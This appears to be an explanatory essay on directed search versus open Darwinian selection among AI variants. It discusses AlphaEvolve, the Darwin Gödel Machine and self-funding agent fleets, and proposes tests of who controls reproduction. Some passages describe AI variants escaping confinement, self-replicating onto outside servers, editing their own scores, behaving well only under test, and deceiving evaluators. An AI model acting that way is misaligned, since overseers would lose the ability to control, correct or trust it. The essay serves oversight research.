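# Directed trial and error and open Darwinian selection among AI variants

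## Two ways of trying out variants

Trial and error is a way to improve a design without fully understanding it. The designer makes several versions, sees how they do, and builds on the better ones. Animal breeders work like this, as do engineers who let a computer generate and test designs, and an artificial intelligence (AI) can do the same with versions of its own code. In natural selection, some variants also spread at the expense of others, but nobody outside compares them, and those that leave more offspring become more common. The two processes are similar enough that people often call both of them evolution, but they differ in what decides which variants continue. Anyone who lets AI systems vary and multiply needs to know which of the two is running.

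A *variant* is one of several versions of a system being tried out. An *evaluator* is a person, test or program outside the variants that selects which to keep and copy. *Directed search* is trial and error in which an evaluator makes that selection. In *open selection*, which is natural selection proper, variants persist or disappear through their own copying and competition for resources.

### One task, done twice

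Suppose someone wants a faster routine for sorting a list of numbers. In a directed search, a program writes 100 versions of the routine. It times each version on the same lists, checks that the numbers come out in order, and ranks the versions by speed. The program then keeps the fastest, deletes the other 99, writes 100 altered versions of the one it kept, and starts again, while the routines themselves only sort.

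Now give each of the 100 routines a few extra instructions that copy the whole routine, sorting code and copying code together, into a free stretch of shared memory. The copying makes occasional mistakes. Once the memory is full, each new copy overwrites an old one. Nobody times anything. (Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, worked roughly like this.)

In an invented example, the sorting code takes up 80 instructions, the copying code takes up 20, and a routine copies one instruction per tick of the clock. Complete routines then double in number every 100 ticks. Sooner or later a copying mistake drops the sorting code, leaving a 20-instruction remnant that doubles every 20 ticks. If an otherwise empty memory starts with one of each, after 200 ticks it holds 4 complete routines and 1,024 remnants that cannot sort. In the timed trial, a routine with the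 same mistake would have failed the first check.

In the timed trial, the searching program does all the copying. Places in the next round are scarce, and a routine succeeds by getting a good time on the test. In the shared memory, the routines copy themselves, memory is scarce, and a routine succeeds by having many copies there. Sorting no longer counts toward success, although every original routine could sort.

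The most important difference is who does the copying, because it determines the others. *Control of reproduction* is the power to decide which variants get copied, how often, and which ones end. With some materials, the engineer starts out without this control. *Evolution of Things* (2011) contrasts evolving robots, where the hard part is producing new robots at all, with evolving bacteria for a medical or chemical job. Bacteria already reproduce by themselves, so the engineer only has to add evaluation and selection. Software can be of either kind. A sorting routine can't copy itself unless somebody gives it a way to do so or it gains access to tools that can copy it.

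### Conditions that both processes meet

Biologists have a short test for whether natural selection can act on a population. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, in a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
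2. Differences in reproduction: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring.

The population will change as long as the three conditions hold. In a 1985 restatement, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin called the conditions necessary as well as sufficient, and he defined heredity more simply, as the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents.

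The conditions are minimal. Lewontin noted that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance, and that the units need not be organisms. He described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with building blocks and a copying enzyme, evolved into faster-copying forms. Scarcity is not required either. Two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Likewise, the remnants in the shared memory were already taking over while there was plenty of room, and the shortage of space only causes the remaining sorters to be overwritten as well.

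A breeder's programme also passes this test. Sheep differ in their wool, lambs take after their parents, and the sheep with the finest wool leave more lambs because the owner breeds only from those. The timed search passes too. The routines differ, altered versions of the winner resemble it, and the winner leaves 100 descendants while the other 99 routines leave none. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not distinguish directed search from open selection, because the second condition, as Lewontin himself pointed out, does not specify *why* some types reproduce more than others. It is met whether a routine leaves more copies because someone timed it and chose it or because it is good at filling memory.

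Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an article about a paper on "evolvable AI" that the biologist Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote, states that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. That seems right, since people copy models, the models differ, and developers reuse some more than others. But dog breeding meets the conditions too, so they don't determine how much control people have over the selection. The article separates a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario with little oversight. In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), Boudry and Friederich make the point against the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that we should expect advanced AIs to become selfish and bent on dominance. They reply that domestication satisfies the minimal definition of natural selection, yet the people who do the selecting can favour docility. Their reply leaves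 open whether firms in a race would select for docility, but it does show that the conditions alone don't support Hendrycks's conclusion.

### Darwin's three kinds of selection

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin reasoned from what breeders had done to what might happen in the wild. He chose the term "natural selection" to mark its relation to human selection, which he divided into two kinds, making three kinds of selection in all.

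In methodical selection, a breeder selects with a definite aim. The clearest case in *The Origin of Species* is the merino sheep of Saxony, where men practised selection as a trade. They put each sheep on a table and studied it closely three times, months apart, marking and classing it each time, and only the very best were bred.

Unconscious selection happens when owners breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed. Two English sheep farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock descended from the stock of the breeder Robert Bakewell. For more than fifty years neither brought in outside blood, yet the flocks grew so different that they looked like separate varieties, which neither man had intended. Darwin took the story from the agricultural writer Youatt, and it rests on how the sheep looked rather than on measurements. Chance differences between two closed flocks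 could account for part of the result, but the general point about breeding is sound, because each owner was choosing which animals to breed and those choices added up.

Darwin illustrated natural selection with an imaginary case. Wolves in some district live on various prey, and deer, the fastest of these, become more numerous when food is hardest to find. The fastest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving and leaving young. Darwin compared this to the way people make greyhounds faster, either by careful selection or simply because each person tries to keep the best dogs. All three processes change the animals in much the same way.

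Buckley and Burgess controlled reproduction throughout, as the Saxon sheep-classers did, so both farmers were evaluators under the definitions above. But they had no standard that stayed fixed from one generation to the next. A directed search can therefore produce a result nobody chose even if the variants never take over their own copying. The remedy for this failure is a better evaluator, whereas the failure in the shared memory calls for a restraint on copying.

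Human and natural selection can also act on the same herd at once. *The Origin of Species* observes that livestock that must find their own food for part of the year are under natural selection even though they have an owner, and that this might produce different sub-breeds in two countries. An owner who picks the calmest cattle in spring is choosing among those that survived the winter. A real trial can therefore involve both kinds of selection.

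### Fitness, generations and accumulation

A variant's *fitness*, in the biologist's sense, is the number of copies or descendants it leaves, whatever the cause. Its score is the mark an evaluator gives it. Engineers often use "fitness" to mean the score. *The most powerful computing in the universe?* (Eiben, 2002) lays out the vocabulary of evolutionary computing, the field that evolves solutions to problems inside a computer, and there "fitness" corresponds to the quality of a candidate solution. This usage is harmless when the score alone determines the number of copies, as the program in the timed trial ensures. Where score and fitness can differ, it hides the difference, which is what needs watching. Darwin passed on a report that among the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons more chicks die in the egg than manage to break out, so fanciers help them hatch. Such a bird has a top score but,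 without the fancier's help, very low fitness. The remnants in the shared memory have a score of zero and very high fitness. Fitness also depends on surroundings. In the RNA experiments that Lewontin described, a mutant and the original both doubled every 1.0 minutes in the plain mixture, but with an inhibitor present the mutant took 2.0 minutes and the original 4.1. At those rates, a mutant that started in equal numbers would outnumber the original by roughly 40,000 to one after an hour.

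A *generation* also means something different in the two processes. In a directed search it is one round of proposing, testing and keeping, and the evaluator sets its length, so if the tests take a week, the next generation starts a week later. In open selection a generation is the time a variant needs to produce a copy, which varies between *lineages* (a lineage is a variant together with all its descendants). Over the 200 ticks in the shared memory, the complete routines went through two generations and the remnants through ten. Because lineages copy themselves at different rates, nobody can inspect "the tenth generation" of the whole population at once, and the lineages that most need inspection may well be the ones that go through the most generations before anyone inspects them.

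Selection gets its power from being *cumulative*, which means that each round starts from what the last one gained. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses the old example of a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and a single correct phrase. One random spin of all the wheels has a 1 in 26²³ chance of hitting the phrase, so at one guess a second the expected wait is about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about 10 minutes even when the letters must come right in a fixed order. If they may come right in any order, Arthur's formula gives about a minute and a half. Making many more random guesses does not make up for starting over each time. A billion guesses can be expected to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion guessers making a billion guesses each can be expected to find one of only about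 12. Breeders knew the effect of cumulative selection from practice. According to *The Origin of Species*, Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in a pigeon in three years but needed six for head and beak.

The lock example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because every correct letter earns credit. If a task gives no score until the whole answer is right, the searcher is back to guessing at random. Arthur concedes that where every intermediate step has to be workable, a path to the goal may be very long or may not exist. Accumulation can also fail when the rate of copying error is above what Arthur calls the error threshold, because each round then loses what the last one found. A single round of ranking, however strict, accumulates nothing. After someone times 100 sorting routines and keeps the best, the search becomes cumulative only when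 the next 100 are altered versions of the winner.

Arthur's example has a single lock that never makes another, so it needs neither a population nor reproduction. He also counts the training of a neural network, since one network keeps small adjustments that reduce its error. This example fits less well, because training computes the direction of each adjustment rather than relying on chance. But the lock is enough to show that the power of cumulative search does not come from variants copying themselves, so a designer can prevent them from doing so without losing anything essential to the search.

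### When an AI does the trying

It is easy to tell which process is running with sorting routines, because the timer and the routines are separate programs that can do different things. But an AI that tries out variants of itself may write the variants, run the tests and start the copies. Its *successor*, a new system that an earlier AI has wholly or partly designed or produced, may take over the testing in the next round.

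Boudry and Friederich compare the evolution of AI with that of wild organisms along several dimensions taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. They think the most important difference is likely to be that intelligent agents direct the evolution of AI. They expect these agents to be human designers at first and later, perhaps, self-improving AIs. They also think AIs that went *feral*, reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. An AI experimenting on itself might be directing its own evolution or going feral. Foresight makes it good at breeding variants, but would also help a variant that could copy itself find more places to put the copies. So the experimenter's intelligence does not settle which process is under way. When an AI tries out variants of itself, what ensures that a variant's score determines whether it is copied, and who can stop a variant that copies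 itself regardless of its score?

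## How to tell who controls reproduction

The timed trial and the shared memory are two extremes. In most real processes, reproduction depends partly on an evaluator's decisions and partly on the variants' own success at copying, so classifying a process means finding out how, and how much, each contributes.

### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith, whose dimensions Boudry and Friederich borrow, offers a tool for such matters of degree. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of his book, explains what he wanted from it. Short recipes for natural selection, such as Lewontin's conditions, try to cover every genuine case and to describe a clear mechanism at the same time, and Godfrey-Smith thinks they can't do both. So he drops the yes-or-no verdict and places each population in a *Darwinian space*, whose axes measure properties that affect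 how natural selection works. He names five:

- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V) is how much the individuals differ.
- Competitive interaction (α) is how far one individual reproduces at the expense of others.
- Continuity, or smoothness, of the fitness landscape (C) is high when a small change in an individual makes only a small change in its fitness.
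- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far differences in reproduction come from what the individuals are like. Longer limbs count as intrinsic, a lightning strike does not.

Populations that score high are the paradigm cases, in which selection can build useful new structures. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on the book, describes what happens when a score is very low. With low H, copying mistakes destroy improvements faster than selection accumulates them. With low S, success is practically random, so the population drifts. With low C, no series of small improvements leads to the best designs, so the population gets stuck on poor ones.

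A population can also move through the space. The ancestors of our body cells were free-living single cells that competed with one another. Cells inside a body still divide, but they compete much less, and only those in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm, have descendants in the next generation. A cell's reproductive success therefore depends mostly on its position and hardly on its own qualities, so S is low. Godfrey-Smith calls this movement "de-Darwinizing", and cancer occurs when some cells start competing again. A software designer could de-Darwinize a population in a similar way by making every working copy from one protected original, so that nothing a working copy does can lead to it having descendants.

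Godfrey-Smith calls his list of axes "obviously incomplete" and concedes that the properties on it are hard to measure. He answers that the space is a heuristic and that "high" and "low" may be the only usable scores. O'Connor doubts that rough scores remove the difficulty, because populations can evolve differently on landscapes with the same average C. For example, a landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere may have the same average C as one that is half flat and half rugged, and it isn't obvious which should count as "high".

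The five axes measure how strongly selection can act on a population, but not who is doing the selecting, which matters a great deal for telling directed search from open selection. The timed trial and the shared memory score similarly on H, V, α and S. Both have heredity and variation, and routines compete in both, at least once the memory is full. A routine's own qualities also decide how it fares in both processes, its speed in the timed trial and its length in the shared memory. If anything, the timed trial is the more paradigmatic, since its routines compete from the first round.

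### Guided and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich place selection on an axis from blind to deliberate. Intelligent agents can guide a process by designing the variation or by choosing among the variants, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more consequential. In their discussion of crops, plant breeders sometimes bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations. The variation is then blind, but the breeders still decide which plants to grow again. Conversely, a routine in the shared memory might contain code that proposes promising changes to its offspring, but which offspring lasted would still depend on the limits of memory.

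Biologists usually separate domesticated from undomesticated animals by asking who controls their reproduction, because whoever controls it determines which genes have a chance of reaching the next generation. Feeding and housing an animal doesn't give people this control. People feed and house cats, but the overwhelming majority of cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard cats as incompletely domesticated at best. Control of reproduction therefore comes in degrees. Boudry and Friederich point out that it also doesn't guarantee safety, since AI systems would be fully domesticated even if an army selected them for lethality.

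Their axis doesn't show who is guiding selection. If an AI that had escaped human control planned its own successors, selection would still be guided, but not by anyone people could hold to account. So an engineer also needs to know whether the evaluator that people set up is the one whose choices take effect.

### Five questions to ask of a running process

It helps to settle first what counts as a copy. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts from an everyday idea of reproduction as the making of a new individual, caused mainly by particular earlier individuals of the same kind. It then describes cases that don't clearly fit. A grove of quaking aspen may look like a thousand trees but grow from one root system, so a new trunk is arguably just growth. A prion, a misfolded protein, makes other proteins misfold in the same way, which looks more like transforming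 those proteins than producing new ones.

Software has both problems. A thousand running instances of one model resemble the aspen grove, and an agent that edits its own files in place changes without multiplying, unless somebody saves the old version too. No unit is correct for all purposes, but the best one for classifying a process is whatever the keep-or-discard decision applies to, usually versions. Running instances need a separate count if they can outlive the withdrawal of their version.

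With the unit fixed, five questions cover most of what one needs to know:

1. Who makes the copies?
2. Who sets the criterion for keeping a variant, and who can change it?
3. Do the variants draw on a shared resource that decides whether they persist?
4. Does a rejected variant really end?
5. Can the variants affect the evaluator?

The useful question is who could withhold a copy, because something can make every copy without controlling reproduction. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. The infected cell makes both the genetic material and the protein coat of each new virus particle, and the parent particle contributes no matter. Yet retroviruses clearly evolve, often to our harm, and the cell has no way to withhold a copy. The program in the timed trial also makes every copy, but it copies only what it has ranked first. An agent may type the command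 that starts its successor and still not control reproduction, if another program has to approve the command.

*The criterion.* Setting a rule and deciding who satisfies it can be separate powers. In Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, AI agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and breed according to their market value. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) gives the rules. An agent may produce two children when the total value of its tokens, counting those not yet in circulation, reaches a threshold, which stood at 500,000 at the time. An agent whose value falls below a certain level "dies", and what remains in its wallet goes to its parent. The developers chose these thresholds and could presumably move them. But which agents reach them depends on market dynamics and online attention rather than on a predefined benchmark, as *Conversable Complexity* (2026) observes.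 The developers control how hard it is to breed, and traders largely control who breeds. (Whether a market's choices amount to guided selection is a dispute for a later section.)

Whether competition for a scarce resource is a sign of open selection depends on who hands the resource out. Competition alone isn't enough, because routines in a timed trial compete too. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) compares several arrangements for agents that earn money. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps all its revenue, the developer can't control it through money. If all copies share a pool with the developer, the developer can hinder their operation or reproduction by withdrawing the funds. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet for its own running costs and pays the developer a kind of tax on any surplus. The developer then profits from the agents but can't cut off the money they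 need to run. Someone who looked only at the flow of money to the developer might easily mistake this for control.

Deleting a rejected variant from an archive does not end it if a backup, a public download or a running instance survives elsewhere. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent lives on a blockchain and pays its own running costs. It freezes only when its wallet is empty, and anyone who refills the wallet can revive it, even decades later. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it shows what this kind of infrastructure permits rather than what agents have been seen to do. Ordinary software can also be paused without being ended. A frozen variant leaves no descendants while it stays frozen, so determining who controls its reproduction requires finding out who can restart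 it.

*Influence on the evaluator.* A variant's influence on its evaluator is troubling when the variant changes the criterion or the measurement. It might edit the file that holds its score, or behave well only while someone is testing it. Pleasing the evaluator is trivial by comparison, since every successful variant does that. Boudry and Friederich remark that one could claim the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate breeders by producing cute dogs, but this explains nothing, since breeders wanted cute dogs. They agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they add that such deception seems to presuppose the selfishness that Hendrycks wants evolution to explain, and that it would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the deception is still a problem for an engineer,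 because the evaluator has failed whether or not the process was Darwinian.

### The reversed-ranking test

The five answers may conflict, and some will rest on a design document rather than on what the system does. An experiment can help, though none of the works above proposes it and it has no track record. The experimenter reverses the evaluator's ranking, changes nothing else, and checks whether the make-up of the population shifts to match.

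To run the test, an experimenter records for several generations which types of variant are gaining and which are losing, then makes the evaluator treat its worst score as its best, changes nothing else, and keeps recording. In the timed trial, slow routines would take over within a round. The shared memory has no ranking to reverse, and if someone added a timer that only printed a ranking, reversing that ranking would not affect the remnants.

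Observing that high scorers spread is weaker evidence of who controls reproduction, because the same trait may both earn a high score and help a variant copy itself. A cattle owner who breeds from the calmest animals in spring will see the herd grow calmer. But if calm cattle also survive the winter better, the herd might have grown calmer anyway. The owner could separate the two effects by breeding from the wildest animals for a few years.

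A simple model with two types, A and B, helps interpret a mixed result. Suppose the evaluator prefers A. In each round, its preference multiplies the favoured type's numbers by *e*, while B's superior copying multiplies B's numbers by *c*. The ratio of A to B therefore changes by a factor of *e*/*c* per round. After the reversal, the evaluator prefers B, so B has both advantages and the factor becomes 1/(*ec*).

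With *e* = 3 and *c* = 2, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by 1.5 each round before the reversal and by 1/6 afterwards, so whichever variant the evaluator favors spreads. With *e* = 1.5 and *c* = 2, the factors are 0.75 and about 0.33, so B spreads either way and the evaluator only changes how fast. The direction reverses only if *e* is larger than *c*. Both strengths can be calculated from the two measured factors, since dividing the first by the second gives *e*² and multiplying them gives 1/*c*². This assumes that the two effects multiply and stay constant, which real ones may not.

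When breeding from the worst variants is expensive or dangerous, a milder test is to make an isolated copy of the process and have the evaluator there favour variants with a harmless feature, such as a comment in the code. If the share of variants with that feature does not rise, the evaluator has little control over which variants reproduce.

### Five cases

The table applies the questions and the test to five kinds of process. In a hyperparameter sweep, an engineer trains one model under many settings and keeps the best result. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. The coding agent rewrites its own code, and a surrounding program runs each new version on a benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in the next section, is an agent of this kind. A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other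 machines across a network.

| | Hyperparameter sweep | Genetic algorithm | Self-rewriting coding agent | Agents that pay for their own computing | Computer worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copies? | The engineer's program, if it makes any | The search program | The agent writes them, the surrounding program saves and starts them | The agents | The worm, on its victims' machines |
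| Who sets the criterion and can change it? | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer | Nobody ranks the agents; an operator may still be able to change their rules | Nobody |
| Does a shared resource decide who persists? | Computing time, which the engineer allots | Places in the population, which the program allots | Archive places and computing time, which the program allots | Yes, money | Yes, machines open to attack |
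| Does a rejected variant end? | Yes, apart from saved files | Yes | Depends on the archive and on what else the agent can reach | A bankrupt agent stops, but may be revivable | Only where someone removes it |
| Can variants affect the evaluator? | Hardly | Only through flaws in the test | Yes, if they can reach the tests or the scores | There is no evaluator | There is no evaluator, though a worm may attack the software that removes it |
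| Would the population follow a reversed ranking? | Yes, for the single choice | Yes | Yes, while only the surrounding program can start copies | No ranking to reverse; new rules might do the same work | No ranking to reverse |

The sweep is firmly under control, but it hardly involves reproduction. Arthur describes a "progressive sieve", a cylinder with finer and finer meshes through which someone pours beads of different sizes. The last mesh alone would have given the same result, even though the beads seem to undergo selection in stages. A sweep that drops the worst half of its settings at each stage filters a fixed set of candidates in much the same way, so nothing accumulates.

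Genetic algorithms are the clearest case of directed search. A program ranks and copies the variants, so people don't inspect each round, but Boudry and Friederich note that people still launch, stop and modify the process.

For the coding agent, the answers depend more on its permissions than on the design of the search. If the agent can only submit a file for testing, it resembles the genetic algorithm. If it also has a password for a cloud account, it can start copies that the surrounding program never ranked. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, and lists a service agent that escapes its confinement and replicates as one possible origin. According to the survey, copying onto outside infrastructure was still out of reach for such agents in June 2026. That judgement needs rechecking with every new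 generation of models, and each agent needs to be reclassified whenever its access changes.

The reversed-ranking test checks whether scores determine which versions are copied, but not whether those scores are meaningful. Suppose the coding agent can write its own score. After a reversal, the versions that report the lowest scores will spread, so the process passes the test. The engineer still controls reproduction but not the result, because the benchmark no longer measures ability.

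### Agents that rent their own servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a detailed example of agents that pay their own expenses. Their EternalSeedBox, described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, is a fleet of programs that share media files. Each program, or node, rents a server and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours it checks its finances, extends its lease if less than 30 days remain, and starts a child node if it can afford one. If it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest node it can find and lets the lease expire.

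Nodes inherit one variable trait, called caution. A node with caution *c* starts a child only if it would still have funds for 60 × (1 + *c*) days afterwards. Caution lies between 0.35 and 0.9, so the required reserve ranges from 81 to 114 days. A child gets its parent's value plus a small random change, and the program then moves the result a fifth of the way towards 0.5.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real node code in a simulated market, with mock income set far above realistic earnings. Over 510 simulated days, the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths. After day 200, while income flowed, the less cautious half of the nodes produced 0.0294 children per node per day, about 50 percent more than the 0.0198 produced by the more cautious half. Caution, a heritable trait, affected how many descendants a node left even though nobody had ranked the nodes.

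This is weaker evidence of evolution than it may seem. The advantage is partly built in, since the rule lets less cautious nodes breed with smaller reserves. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, but the make-up of the fleet doesn't clearly show this. On day 450, the least cautious group made up about 40 percent of live nodes and the most cautious about 43 percent, while the middle group had shrunk to 16 percent. The experiment was also a single run with only a few dozen nodes alive at a time, and the pull towards 0.5 worked against any lasting trend.

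Anyone who can change this fleet's code can control its reproduction. The thesis presents the fleet as running without a human operator once the first node is up, and that is true of the day-to-day decisions. But every node checks a code repository each minute and installs whatever it finds, without verifying a signature. There is no ranking to reverse, but one person with access to the repository could quickly change the formula so that *cautious* nodes need the smaller reserve, which should reverse the trait's effect on birth rates across the whole fleet. Someone who stole the right password could do the same. No lineage could evolve to resist the change, because caution is the only trait that varies, and a node cannot inherit a refusal to update. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace the update mechanism with community voting, which would transfer this power to the voters.

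The answer therefore depends on whether one asks who decides now or who could step in. Day to day, the fleet is under open selection, with an override. How useful the override is depends on whether anyone is watching and how quickly it works. The simulation suggests that it could take effect with a delay. When the fleet reached 60 live nodes, the simulation cut off all mock income, but the population still peaked at between 70 and 83, presumably because nodes with savings kept breeding.

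### Where the test gives no clear answer

At one extreme, the worm copies itself without anyone's permission, so nobody controls its reproduction. But Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, and the same holds for a worm whose copies are all identical. Such a worm has gone feral without evolving. Open selection among its copies would begin only if they started to differ in ways that they passed on.

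Antivirus software is a harder case when there are several kinds of worm. It removes the kinds it recognises, which lets unfamiliar kinds spread. If it were reversed, so that it spared familiar worms and removed the others, different kinds would become common. Taken literally, the reversed-ranking test would therefore class the software as an evaluator, although it doesn't control the worms' reproduction. It influences which kinds are common, as a hard winter influences the make-up of a herd.

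A positive result shows that the evaluator influences reproduction. To show that it controls reproduction, we must also check whether copying would stop if the evaluator rejected every variant. In the timed trial, copying would stop at once. Among the worms, it would continue wherever the software was missing.

Chance can also obscure who controls reproduction. In a small population, or one with low S, the shares of different types change at random whatever the evaluator does, so a few generations of records are not enough to distinguish a response from noise. Low H has a similar effect because the offspring of the favoured variants don't resemble them. Repeating the reversal several times helps with noise but not with low H.

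The test also requires telling the types apart. Boudry and Friederich stress that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which tangles lines of descent. Agents that exchange code would tangle them too. A lineage might then die out after a reversal while its most successful routine survived inside its rivals. The population would appear to have followed the evaluator, even though the trait that mattered had not. In such cases it is better to track particular pieces of code or behaviour than whole lineages.

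## Building a search loop that an outside evaluator controls

An engineer who builds a search from scratch can decide in advance who will control reproduction. A directed search has five parts. A *proposer* writes new variants, the evaluator scores them, and an *archive* stores variants for later use. A parent rule picks which stored variants the proposer will alter next, and a stopping rule ends the run. The archive and the parent rule mostly determine which variants reproduce, so these are the parts to protect from tampering by the variants.

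### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, built at Google DeepMind, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program to raise the score an evaluator gives it. The user writes the evaluator, a function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) give the simple example of finding the largest graph with some property. The evaluator runs the candidate, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score.

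The user also supplies a starting program and marks the blocks of code that may change. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A controller program draws a parent from the archive, along with some earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The controller applies the edits and the evaluator runs the result.
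5. Promising children go into the archive with their scores.

The run stops when it has used up a fixed computing budget. The archive uses ideas from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell, while an island model keeps several populations mostly apart. Both prevent one early success from crowding out everything else.

This works well where a machine can check the answer. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the models the original program instead of earlier successes, the results were markedly worse, as we would expect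 from Arthur's lock example.

Google also used the system on its own computers. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. A faster version of one routine used to train Google's Gemini models cut their training time by 1 percent. Gemini models had proposed the code, so Gemini slightly sped up its own training, but engineers chose the routine and decided what to measure.

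These evaluators made it hard for a bad program to score well. For the matrix problem, the evaluator rounds every number in a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a near miss can't pass as exact. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job, so even a terrible rule can't send a job to a machine without room for it. For the training routine, engineers collected real inputs from users, used half in the search, and tested the result on the other half. Tests that need little computing run before those that need more, which matters when a full evaluation can take 100 hours of computing. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but this optional check is the weakest because the grade is an opinion.

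Writing a good evaluator takes a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. People still supply the evaluator in later uses. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on encrypted data with Google's chips, a programmer provides the instructions, the seed code and the evaluator. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud likewise tells customers to specify the metrics. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so people outside the large companies can now run such searches too, and the quality of the evaluators is up to them.

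*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many more problems, says the loop "mimics natural selection". It does mimic variation and unequal copying, but no program in the archive copies itself, so a program can leave descendants only if the controller draws it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The variants in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Each agent writes its own successors. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, test each change on coding benchmarks instead.

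The run starts with one simple agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the surrounding program picks a parent agent. The parent reviews the logs of its earlier tests, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The underlying language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the self-modification step) stays frozen. The program discards a child that doesn't compile or can no longer edit code, and archives every other child, regardless of score.

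The parent rule first excludes agents with perfect scores. Each remaining agent gets a weight *w* = *s* × *h*, where

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*).

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. If one agent solves 50 percent of the tasks and another solves 20 percent, and neither has children yet, their weights are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the better agent is more than ten times as likely to be the parent. Each working child lowers an agent's weight, which prevents one high scorer from dominating reproduction. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen if the other still has none.

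Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The team also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed. The scores below are for the best agent on the subset of tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
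| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one poor edit hampers every later change. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a search that always built on the highest scorer would probably have abandoned those branches. Letting improved agents write the changes also helped. About 51 percent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33 percent when the starting agent wrote every change.

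A winner also needs a second test, because picking the best of many variants on a small test partly selects for luck. The Polyglot subset had only 50 tasks, so the full system's lead over the highest-scorer version was just four tasks. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the subset but 30.7 percent of the whole benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2 percent on the whole benchmark. Still, more than half of the improvement remained on the whole benchmark. The search was also reasonably repeatable, as three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

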